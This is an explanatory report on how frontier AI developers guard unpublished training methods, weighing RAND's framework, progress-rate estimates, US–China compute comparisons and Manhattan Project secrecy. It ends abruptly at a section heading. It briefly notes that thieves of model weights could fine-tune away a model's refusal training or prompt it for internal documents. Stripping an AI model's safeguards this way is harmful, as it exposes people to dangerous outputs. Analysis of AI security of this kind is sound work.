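# Protecting algorithmic secrets and research insights in AI development

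## What algorithmic secrets are and why they are hard to guard

An algorithmic secret is unpublished knowledge of how to build or run artificial intelligence (AI) models better. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them), hold many such secrets, including network designs, ways of cleaning data, settings for training runs that last months, and records of failed experiments. They also own model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model and fit in a file. Someone who steals the weights can run that one model, but someone with enough chips and engineers who learns the methods can build the next several models.

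Competitors and foreign governments have reasons to want this knowledge, and researchers have reasons to talk about it, because they need their colleagues' results to do their own work. Security specialists first focused on protecting model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, published a scheme for guarding weights in 2024 and one for guarding algorithmic secrets in July 2026.

### How developers make a language model

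A language model predicts text. It is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the strengths of the connections between units are called weights. Training software repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This runs on specialised chips, which supply the computing power known as compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, development runs from collecting data through pretraining and post-training to deployment, and each stage needs its own mix of data, labour and compute.

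Frontier developers publish little about how they carry out these stages. But Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, released the weights, code, data mixtures and settings of a small model, so their account shows the kind of detail that other developers keep private.

Developers choose a model's architecture before training it. Almost every leading model is a transformer, a design whose "attention" mechanism picks out which earlier words matter most for the next one. Liu and colleagues chose a type of transformer called a mixture-of-experts. In most of the model's layers, a router sends each token (a word or a fragment of one) to 6 of 64 small sub-networks, the "experts", and two further experts process every token. The model therefore has 16 billion weights but uses only 2.8 billion of them on any one token, which keeps the amount of computation close to that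 of a much smaller model. The general idea has been public for years, so a secret at this step would be something narrower, such as how to stop the router from sending nearly every token to the same few experts. Liu and colleagues do that mainly with a small correction to each expert's score, which they update between training steps at a rate of 0.001.

Developers next gather text, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and choose the proportions of web pages, mathematics and code. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in this text. Instella-MoE was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens, and pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers might keep the filters, the proportions and the order of the data secret. After the main run, for instance, Liu and colleagues trained on about 100 billion tokens of science and reasoning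 text, in several variants with different mixtures, and merged the resulting models into one.

Post-training turns the raw predictor into something useful. Developers typically show it good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then let it attempt tasks and reward the successes. Liu and colleagues froze the balancing correction while training on the paired answers, to limit the drift of tokens between experts. Finding out that this was needed presumably took longer than writing down the instruction, which fits on one line.

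Serving means running the finished model for users, which the field calls inference. Secrets about serving concern speed and cost, though some originate much earlier, in the architecture. Liu and colleagues rearranged the connections between layers so that chips could keep calculating while waiting for data from one another. The change raised pretraining throughput by 12.7 percent, and in a trial on 200 billion tokens, average test scores were almost the same (50.38 with the change, 50.33 without).

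A company can release a model's weights and still keep many of its algorithmic secrets. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of most leading ones, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, leave the training data and full recipe undisclosed or only partly documented. Instella-MoE, unlike most models that people call open, is fully open.

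Secrets can also lose value without anyone learning them. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights or recipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones. Because distillation requires an existing teacher, it cannot directly push past the best current models.

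### RAND's definition and its three kinds

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) prefer the word "insight" in their July RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and define it as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems. An algorithmic secret is an insight that its owner keeps unpublished. Insights include both conceptual breakthroughs and the code that implements them. They exclude compute, weights, raw datasets, and general knowledge that is already public, unless someone has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. A new method of cleaning a raw dataset does count as an insight.

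Algorithmic insights differ in when they affect the model. Pretraining and training-time insights, such as mixture-of-experts and data filtering, change what developers train or how they train it. Work on C4, a public collection of web text, showed that the choice of which pages to discard can materially change the finished model's performance. Another example is the "Chinchilla" finding that, for a fixed amount of compute, training a smaller model on more data often gives better results. A developer trying to keep that finding secret would have had to protect an idea that can be stated in one sentence.

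Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. Low-rank adaptation, for example, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, so fitting a model to a new task takes little compute. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper to run or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model keeps those it would have produced itself, so users get the same text sooner. Some of these insights involve almost no engineering. Researchers found, for example, that adding a phrase like "let's think step by step" to a question could change a model's performance on reasoning problems.

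The categories of algorithmic secrets overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation as both a training strategy and a way to cut serving costs, and mixture-of-experts as both an architecture and a routing method at inference. The overlap matters little because they don't tie security measures to particular categories. A single training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief can target any of the three.

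Knowledge of what does not work belongs in this scheme, even though a failed experiment improves no model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to cover "all the know-how that could meaningfully accelerate AI progress" in someone else's hands, and the codebook they used to sort their experts' remarks includes the importance of knowing what fails. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the compute for the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Whatever share of that earlier spending went to failed ideas, a rival with a list of them could avoid some of it. Negative results are also easy to give away, because a remark like "We tried that at scale and it stopped helping" sounds like shop talk.

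### Six properties of a secret

According to RAND, how hard an insight is to protect depends on four baseline properties. The simplest is size. One person can carry away an idea that takes a few lines of pseudocode by memorizing it, but a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines, and remembering the gist of it would not help a thief much.

Access means the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Sella Nevo, a co-author of both RAND reports, did the arithmetic for weights in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He doubted that the head of any frontier developer has 50 employees they could trust at 98 percent not to steal the weights. Even in such a group, if each member independently has a 98 percent chance of staying honest, the chance that all 50 do is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little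 over a third. For a method that 200 engineers use every day, the same calculation gives less than 2 percent. Real employees do not act independently, and the 98 percent is only illustrative. But the calculation covers only deliberate theft, and an idea can also leak because somebody forgot it was confidential.

Medium is where the insight is held, whether in source code, design documents, slides for the leadership, the weights themselves, or only a few researchers' heads. It determines which methods of spying apply, since a network intrusion can expose a code repository but not a conversation over lunch. Observability is whether outsiders can detect the insight from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but the broad idea of a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, was plain once such models were on sale. An attentive competitor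 can sometimes infer part of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add transferability and shelf life, which they treat as affecting an insight's value to a thief rather than how well its owner can protect it. A transferable insight works across model families, tasks and types of chip. Shelf life is how long an insight remains an advantage, which ends when the field moves on to something better or somebody else has the same idea. Separating these two from the baseline four is a little artificial, because an insight that competitors can work out from a product will not have a long shelf life, however well its owner protects the documents.

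### A file compared with a sentence

The weights are easier to guard in nearly all of these respects. They are one digital object with a known location, and very few people need to copy them. From the second of its five security levels up, RAND's 2024 scheme requires developers to store weights only on servers and never on laptops, which rules out stealing them from a laptop. Their size also helps. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it described a control that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights, so that a theft would either take very long or show up as unusual traffic. For example, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to leave through a connection capped at one megabyte a second. A 200-character message with the gist of a new training method would take a fifth of a millisecond, and nobody monitoring traffic volumes would notice it.

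The message need not touch a monitored network. Experts at RAND's workshop described insights that one person could pass to another in a 30-minute call, and a glance at a screen may be enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an everyday case at an invented company with no internal barriers. A researcher on the data team asks a colleague how a training recipe depends on the mix of text. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. Nobody has acted maliciously, but the recipe is now on a personal device and a commercial messaging platform, where people who have no use for it can read it, and the company has no log of who opened it.

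Requiring insights to stay on servers would not fix this, because researchers have to think with them, argue about them and write them into code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider complete isolation extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. They instead recommend limiting the insights to fewer places and people while also protecting the weights well, since anyone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

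Stolen algorithmic secrets are, however, harder to use than stolen weights. A thief can use weights almost at once with modest compute, but someone with a stolen recipe still needs chips, data and engineers good enough to carry it out. The written recipe may also omit know-how that its inventors never recorded.

### Value and ease of defence

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Its value depends on how much it improves models and how many models it improves, while ease of defence depends on how many words it takes to describe, how many people need it and whether outsiders can see it. A sprawling training pipeline can be valuable and hard to steal, while the transformer's attention mechanism is simple enough, workshop participants said, to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

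Their summary goes further, describing insights as often compact, broadly applicable and easy to transfer, and suggesting that some of the traits that make them valuable also make them hard to secure. If so, value and defensibility are correlated after all, and more valuable insights tend to be harder to protect. Their evidence cannot settle this, because it consists of the judgement of 20 experts, most of them in security and only one listed under AI research, and nobody scored a sample of insights for both value and defensibility. The transformer is also a risky example to generalise from. Ideas that become famous tend to be the ones that people can explain quickly, so any list of celebrated breakthroughs will make valuable ideas look small. Such lists tend to leave out the engineering that keeps a long training run from collapsing, because it rarely gets a name.

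Even the weaker claim is a problem for a security team, because it means that protecting only a few large items is not enough. The team also has to make decisions about small ideas, often before anyone knows how valuable they are. Liu and colleagues tested one modification to the attention mechanism in a short trial, and the average score rose from 49.86 to 50.33. A developer that wants to keep a half-point gain like that secret has to make that decision at the trial stage, before the result spreads through code reviews and slides.

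## How much a training recipe is worth compared with a finished model

A developer deciding whether to hide a method that gives a half-point gain needs some way to value it. Training recipes have no open market, so researchers usually value them by how much extra computing power a company would need to get the same result without the method. This makes it possible to compare a stolen method with a stolen model, or a company that has better methods with one that has more money. However, the extra computing power is hard to measure, and published measurements differ enough to change the conclusion.

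### What a thief gets from each

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model and fine-tune it, for instance to remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could profit by selling access to the public, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI on price. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, though presumably less if free open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. A thief would learn the model's architecture from the weights but little else about making the next model, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could try prompting it for them.

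Stolen weights also lose value quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a stolen model falls tenfold behind the newest models in effective compute within a year, and the thief has to steal again to keep up.

A recipe doesn't provide a model to use right away, but it improves every model its holder trains until a better method replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's preferences. Somebody who had obtained the method before its inventors published it could have made every language model they trained afterwards more usable. A thief without enough chips, data and engineers to use the whole recipe could still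 sell it to somebody who has them, or use part of it to fix a particular weakness in a model.

A finished model is worth more to a thief if it can do AI research itself. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that multiplies its developer's research speed by five. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research just as much and develop new recipes itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* is a well-known case for secrecy, most feared the theft of such a model, but he thought it was some years off. He argued that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do China little good, whereas American companies were already working out the methods for much stronger models. He concluded that they had to protect their methods years before they needed equally strong protection for weights.

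### The arithmetic of a head start

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a company with 10,000 chips finds a way to reach the same capability with half the computation, its multiplier is 2. It can then either free 5,000 chips or train a model for which its rivals would need 20,000.

The advantage wears off as rivals improve their own methods. If those methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years the rivals have gained a factor of g to the power t, and they have caught up once that equals m. Solving for t gives the shelf life of the advantage in years:

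t = ln m / ln g

At g = 3, a 2x method lasts about 7.6 months and a 10x method a little over two years. At g = 6, they last 4.6 months and 15 months, respectively. Duration grows with the logarithm of the gain, so a 10x method lasts only a little more than three times as long as a 2x method.

This model is crude. It assumes the owner makes no new discoveries, when in practice it does. A company whose methods improve as fast as its rivals' can stay the same distance ahead indefinitely, so t measures how long one secret's advantage lasts, not how long the company's lead lasts. The model also assumes that both sides have the same number of chips and that progress is smooth, while real progress seems to come in bursts. The secret may still be worth stealing after t, when rivals have caught up by any route, because a rival that has doubled its efficiency with other methods can perhaps add this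 one. But if a rival finds the same idea next month, the advantage ends then, whatever g is.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that multiplying m by C is valid only if a method gives the same factor at every scale of training. Some methods save much more on large runs than on small ones. Others may not be equivalent to any number of chips. Aschenbrenner expected developers to run out of useful text and hit a "data wall" that no amount of compute would get them past. A method for getting past it would not have a sensible m.

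### How fast methods improve

The calculation depends heavily on the rate g, which nobody knows well. Existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Tadepalli simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, and found that knowing g would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

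The figure of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. According to Tadepalli's summary, they used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. The estimate describes past progress, since the data stop in 2023, and it covers only pretraining. Ho has since pointed out that the 2024 model also assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which rules out any advantage from secrets. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that the true growth rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

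Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and also got about 6. They combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, and assumed that capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures how good the methods are. To find k, they needed models that share a recipe but differ in compute. Only three families had enough public data, Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so a year of better methods was equivalent to multiplying training compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

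Much of the uncertainty comes from k. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods improve fourfold a year based on Llama 2 and twentyfold based on Llama 3.1. Allowing for statistical error, their range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean that methods had not improved at all. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

Other researchers' estimates are at or below the lower of these figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3x a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this agrees closely with the 2024 figure and with a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Gundlach, in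 *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only about 1.6x a year, but held the data and model size fixed, which excludes two of the things that developers work on.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate than these. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. At successive score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the author picked out the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far and fitted a line through them over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to roughly 30,000-fold, which one commenter reasonably took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The author's overall estimate was lower than the weighted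 average, at 20x a year with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

Part of the difference is that MIRI measured how fast followers reach a level that somebody has already reached. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, and they know that the level can be reached. Ho and colleagues (2025) left out models they knew to be distilled.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from his research group, Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress is about 10x a year when post-training is included. His 80 percent interval is 2x to 50x, and he says his guess could change from day to day. Since 2024, he has put his name to estimates of 3x, 6x and 10x. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3x to 60x.

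| Estimate | What it covers | g per year | Life of a 2x method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 17.7 months |
| Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 7.6 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running models, net of hardware and competition | about 3 | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, calibrated on three Llama families | about 6 | 4.6 months |
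| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, all training | about 10 | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | about 20 | 2.8 months |

The right row for a given secret probably depends on whether competitors can access a model that uses it. If the developer has released one, competitors can distil from it, and the catch-up figure fits. If the model stays in-house, competitors have only their own research, and the slower figures fit better.

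Even the table's middle estimate, a tenfold improvement each year, looks doubtful over a longer period. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At that rate the improvement would be about a millionfold, yet the two designs are not very different. One of the two explanations he suggests is that most of the gain came from data, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and machine-written text, on which the largest companies spend billions of dollars. If that is right, much of a recipe's value lies in large datasets and the labour of making them, which nobody can pass on in a 30-minute call.

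The other explanation is scale. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than the LSTM, an older kind of network, in a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Measured progress may therefore owe a lot to a few methods whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. The paper attributes 72 percent of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer. The Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data gave another 3.7x, and the innovations that work equally well at any scale gave 2.6x between them. Stealing all of the scale-independent innovations would therefore have gained a spy less than reading the published Chinchilla paper. These estimates extrapolate from small experiments over about five orders of magnitude, so the exact split deserves little trust.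 But if the general pattern holds, a thief with few chips gains less efficiency from a stolen method than its owner does.

### The dispute over "secret sauce"

Aschenbrenner thought that American companies' secrets would be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He assumed that methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, close to the 2024 estimate, and he expected American companies to be years ahead of Chinese ones by default. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth 10 times more compute and a four-year lead 100 times more. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips raised costs for Chinese developers perhaps threefold. His doubtful assumption is that the lead would be years long.

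His reason was that companies had stopped publishing. Until a couple of years earlier almost everything was public, so everyone's models were similar, and he expected developers and countries to diverge once they could no longer learn from each other's papers. He also forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. That period ended in 2026, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether he was right, because a rival that stole an idea may release a very similar model to one that had the idea independently.

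Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) is part of AI 2027, a scenario in which automated research greatly accelerates AI progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an attempt to quantify the effects of theft, but they decline to do this themselves for any particular insight. Their caution seems sensible given the spread in g. Anyone who forecasts the damage from a stolen method has to choose a row of the table above, and that choice can change the result severalfold.

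In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say they think AI companies don't have many valuable technical secrets. Their evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, despite less compute and worse data. They rank architecture and algorithms as historically the least important part of what insiders know. They do name some real secrets, such as the Chinchilla result, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before Google DeepMind published it, and the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI kept quiet for about ten months.

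They judge that working inside a frontier company is as good as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This headline number covers information that helps make AI go well, much of it about safety practice and whom to trust. It doesn't estimate any company's technical lead, so using it in the formula would be a mistake.

Buck and Anders also acknowledge a weakness in their case in a footnote, which is that developers of open-weight models probably distilled a good deal from closed ones. If so, open-weight models can come close to closed ones in ability even when their developers' methods are far behind, and the small gap in ability is weaker evidence than it seems. Buck and Anders also expect companies to become much more secretive if AI starts to speed up their research. This brings them close to Aschenbrenner, who was mostly writing about the future.

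In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the compute used to train each one and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. For some leading closed models, the compute figure is an estimate. Their regression splits each (transformed) score into a part due to compute, a part due to the release period, a constant for the developer and a remainder particular to the model. The developer's constant represents the secret sauce, and it converts into a multiplier like m, measured against small developers.

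At the frontier, the results favour Redwood's view. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best scorers at the start and end of the period, which alone accounts for more than all of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. Progress shared by all developers was worth 7.5x. That is roughly 3.5x a year between the midpoints of the two periods, close to the 2024 estimate.

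Company-specific advantages, or "secret sauce," are more evident among smaller models. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and company methods contributed about as much to that as shared progress did. The estimated multipliers run from 2.3 for DeepSeek to 60.5 for Microsoft and about 61 for Nvidia. But Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and "teacher" models as secret sauce, and Microsoft's small Phi models are a standard example of training on synthetic data, so a rival that stole only the written method would not get the full 60-fold advantage. For OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose secrets people worry about most, the regression coefficients imply multipliers of about 10 and 9, but the standard errors are so large that the true advantage could be nil.

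According to the abstract, a single company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency. The underlying figure, 41x, is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the model remainders, which are what is left after a regression removes the effects of compute, period and developer. The remainders are pooled over ten major developers, so the figure does not compare two particular models from one company. On a mathematics benchmark, the same gap is 186x. Some of this must come from specialisation, since a model tuned for one purpose can look inefficient on a test of another, and some from errors in the compute figures. But if even a fraction of the 41x is real, a thief could follow a company's secret methods and still get a poor model.

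Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale, although scale still dominated. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with compute driving nearly all progress. The evidence that frontier progress depends mainly on compute is fairly good for the period up to early 2025 and much weaker after that.

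### Fewer chips against better methods

These disputes matter most in the argument about the United States and China, where American developers have more chips. Suppose, for example, that a Chinese company has one fifth of the compute of its American rival, though the real ratio depends on the companies and the year. To match its rival's effective compute, the Chinese company needs m = 5. At g = 3, it would have to be using methods that the American company will not reach for another 17.6 months. The lead it needs falls to 10.8 months at g = 6 and 8.4 months at g = 10. Faster progress in methods makes a chip advantage easier to overcome, because each month of lead makes up for more chips.

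For single models, the gap has sometimes looked larger. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes DeepSeek-V3 as the best open pretrained model of its time, trained with a tenth of the compute of the next best, Llama 3. Taken literally, that factor of ten puts DeepSeek 25 months ahead of Meta at g = 3. More likely, Meta used its compute inefficiently; a commenter on the MIRI post called the largest Llama 3.1 a widely cited case of compute making up for weak algorithms. However, the coefficients of Mertens and colleagues give Meta a multiplier of nearly 5, about twice DeepSeek's, which is a reason for caution when ranking the two countries' methods from public data. DeepSeek's low-cost final training run is also a poor guide to its total resources, since analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

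If the American company in the example has five times the chips and is also a year ahead in methods, which is worth another 3x at g = 3, its total advantage is 15x, equivalent to about 30 months of progress. If the Chinese company steals all of those methods, the advantage drops to 5x, or 17.6 months. The theft is serious, but it does not put the Chinese company ahead. Stolen methods would matter much more if the chip gap closed, because the year's lead in methods would then be the only lead left. Aschenbrenner thought the gap might close because he expected China to be able to build power plants and data centres faster than the United States.

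Secrecy also slows down the people who practise it. Aschenbrenner argued that American companies should accept a 10 percent slowdown, since keeping 90 percent of the pace as a national edge is better than keeping no edge. At g = 3, a year at 90 percent of the pace gives a gain of about 2.7x instead of 3x, a loss of roughly a tenth of effective compute, while giving away the whole year's lead loses a factor of three. But the slowdown is only worth that much if the security works and rivals would not have found the same methods themselves. If they would have found most of them within four or five months, the benefit is much smaller.

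### What Chinese developers publish

Aschenbrenner worried about methods leaking from America to China, but Chinese companies also publish their own methods openly. DeepSeek's paper on V3 described the techniques that Epoch AI credits for the model's low compute: a more economical form of attention, improvements to the mixture-of-experts design, and training the model to predict several tokens at once. DeepSeek also published an account of how it trained R1, its answer to o1. Mertens and colleagues took their figure for how much text Alibaba had used for its Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba's release paper.

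Chinese developers do not publish everything. Buck and Anders note that open-weight developers withhold their data mixes, though they doubt that this matters much. If Ho is right that data explains most of the progress, the data mixes could be more valuable than what the developers publish. Still, an American engineer can learn far more about how DeepSeek trains its models than a Chinese engineer can legally learn about how OpenAI trains its own.

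In terms of effective compute, the side with more chips benefits when the side with fewer publishes its methods. A public method raises m for everybody, so the American company in the example keeps its fivefold advantage and runs the new method on five times as many chips. If the Chinese company had instead kept a 2x method secret, the American advantage would have shrunk to 2.5x until American researchers found an equivalent, which by the formula would take 7.6 months at g = 3.

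American developers would also progress more slowly without Chinese papers, but nobody has measured how much those papers contribute. If they supplied a quarter of the yearly improvement on a logarithmic scale, losing them would cut g from 3 to about 2.3 for American companies. The real share could be far smaller, since companies may already know much of what they read in a DeepSeek paper.

People outside the companies depend more on what developers publish. Buck and Anders say they learn about many aspects of training, including reinforcement learning, from open-weight models. Researchers who estimate g rely on token counts and compute figures that developers choose to release, and American frontier developers release few. If Chinese companies also stopped publishing, perhaps in response to American secrecy, US officials would find it harder to tell how far ahead American companies were.

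## The Manhattan Project and later secret programmes

Aschenbrenner assumed the 10 percent slowdown rather than measuring it. Better evidence of how much secrecy hinders research comes from older programmes, starting with the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its managers relied on compartmentalization, dividing secret information so that each person saw only part of it.

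### Who knew what

American uranium research was compartmentalised before the Army took it over. The US National Counterintelligence Center's history *Security and the Manhattan Project* dates the practice to June 1940, when the research came under a federal defence committee. General Leslie Groves, who took charge in 1942, made it much stricter. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and only Groves knew the whole project. Groves said in a Manhattan Project Voices interview that, as far as he knew, Harry Truman had heard nothing about the project until he became President in 1945.

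Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the common form. Two plants, code-named K-25 and Y-12, used different methods, and a third area, X-10, held an experimental reactor. Each had its own security office. Operators at Y-12 kept the needles on control panels within set limits, and most had no idea what the machines made. Many people on the project first learned its purpose from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Keeping the operators ignorant did little to hinder their work, because a supervisor could put everything they needed to know into a few instructions.

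Knowledge was harder to compartmentalise at Hanford, in Washington State. Its reactors made plutonium, the other bomb material, and the chemical company du Pont built them from a design by physicists in Chicago. The construction crews needed to know as little as the operators in Tennessee, but du Pont's engineers and the physicists needed a lot of information from each other. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory, complained that they communicated through a "question-answer game". Szilard (1944), *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, his notes for a talk with the government's head of wartime research, gives the spacing of the reactors as an example. When asked only what distance would be safe, the physicists made the most pessimistic assumptions they could think of and answered ten miles. The site needed 180 miles of roads and 160 miles of railway. Szilard thought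 they would have given a very different answer if asked for the best compromise between safety, labour and time.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, got an exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that the scientists needed weekly colloquia and other exchanges to solve difficult problems. Groves tolerated this within the laboratory in return for a remote site where the Army controlled travel and read the mail. The exception probably helped in 1944, when measurements showed that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simplest type of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around implosion, a harder design that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Chemists, explosives experts and theorists had to change plans at the same time, which would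 have been much slower if the reason had been known only to their managers.

### What the compartments failed to stop

The project leaked often, mostly through carelessness. Investigators pursued more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information from September 1943 on, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), which draws on the project's declassified official history. In one case, Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about the energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. According to the official history, people kept the secret mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and less because of the threat of prosecution.

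There were at least three spies at Los Alamos. Groves's security forces tapped phones and read letters but caught none of them, historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came over with the British team in 1943. According to Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, a Soviet file shows that he first handed over material in September 1941, before the Army was involved. Fuchs worked on uranium separation in New York and then on bomb theory at Los Alamos, so his jobs gave him access to two of the compartments that Groves most wanted to keep apart. He confessed after decrypted Soviet cables led investigators to him in 1949. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, also passed secrets from Los Alamos. Pruitt, writing for History.com, says the public learned his identity only in the mid-1990s, when the government released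 the cables.

Need-to-know limits which secrets a disloyal person can give away, but it doesn't protect the ones they need for their work. Vetting was supposed to keep disloyal people out, but Groves was willing to overrule it. Army investigators suspected Oppenheimer because of his past Communist associations, and one recommended replacing him, training a substitute or keeping him under close watch. Groves ordered his clearance in July 1943 because the project could not do without him. He later wrote that speed was "paramount" in every security decision. As far as anyone has shown, Groves was right about Oppenheimer, but investigators focused on him while another physicist on the project was passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

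Historians disagree about how much the spies helped. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate that Fuchs brought the test forward by six months to two years, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years a conservative figure. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions about two years, but for all the scientists who passed secrets, including perhaps ten who have never been identified. By the first estimate, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without his help between early 1950 and the summer of 1951. That fits the CIA's 1946 forecast of a bomb between 1950 and 1953, although the forecast was a guess.

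In the 1990s, after former intelligence officers had claimed the credit for the Soviet bomb, Soviet scientists published the secret record and gave their own account. They acknowledged that the intelligence had helped them avoid dead ends, but said it left many questions they had to answer themselves. Some of the intelligence therefore showed them what not to try, as an AI developer's records of failed experiments could do for a competitor. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and train people to run them, and the stolen papers could shorten that work only to a limited extent.

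The secrecy itself also revealed information. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the silence meant somebody was working on a bomb.

### Szilard's complaint and the reply

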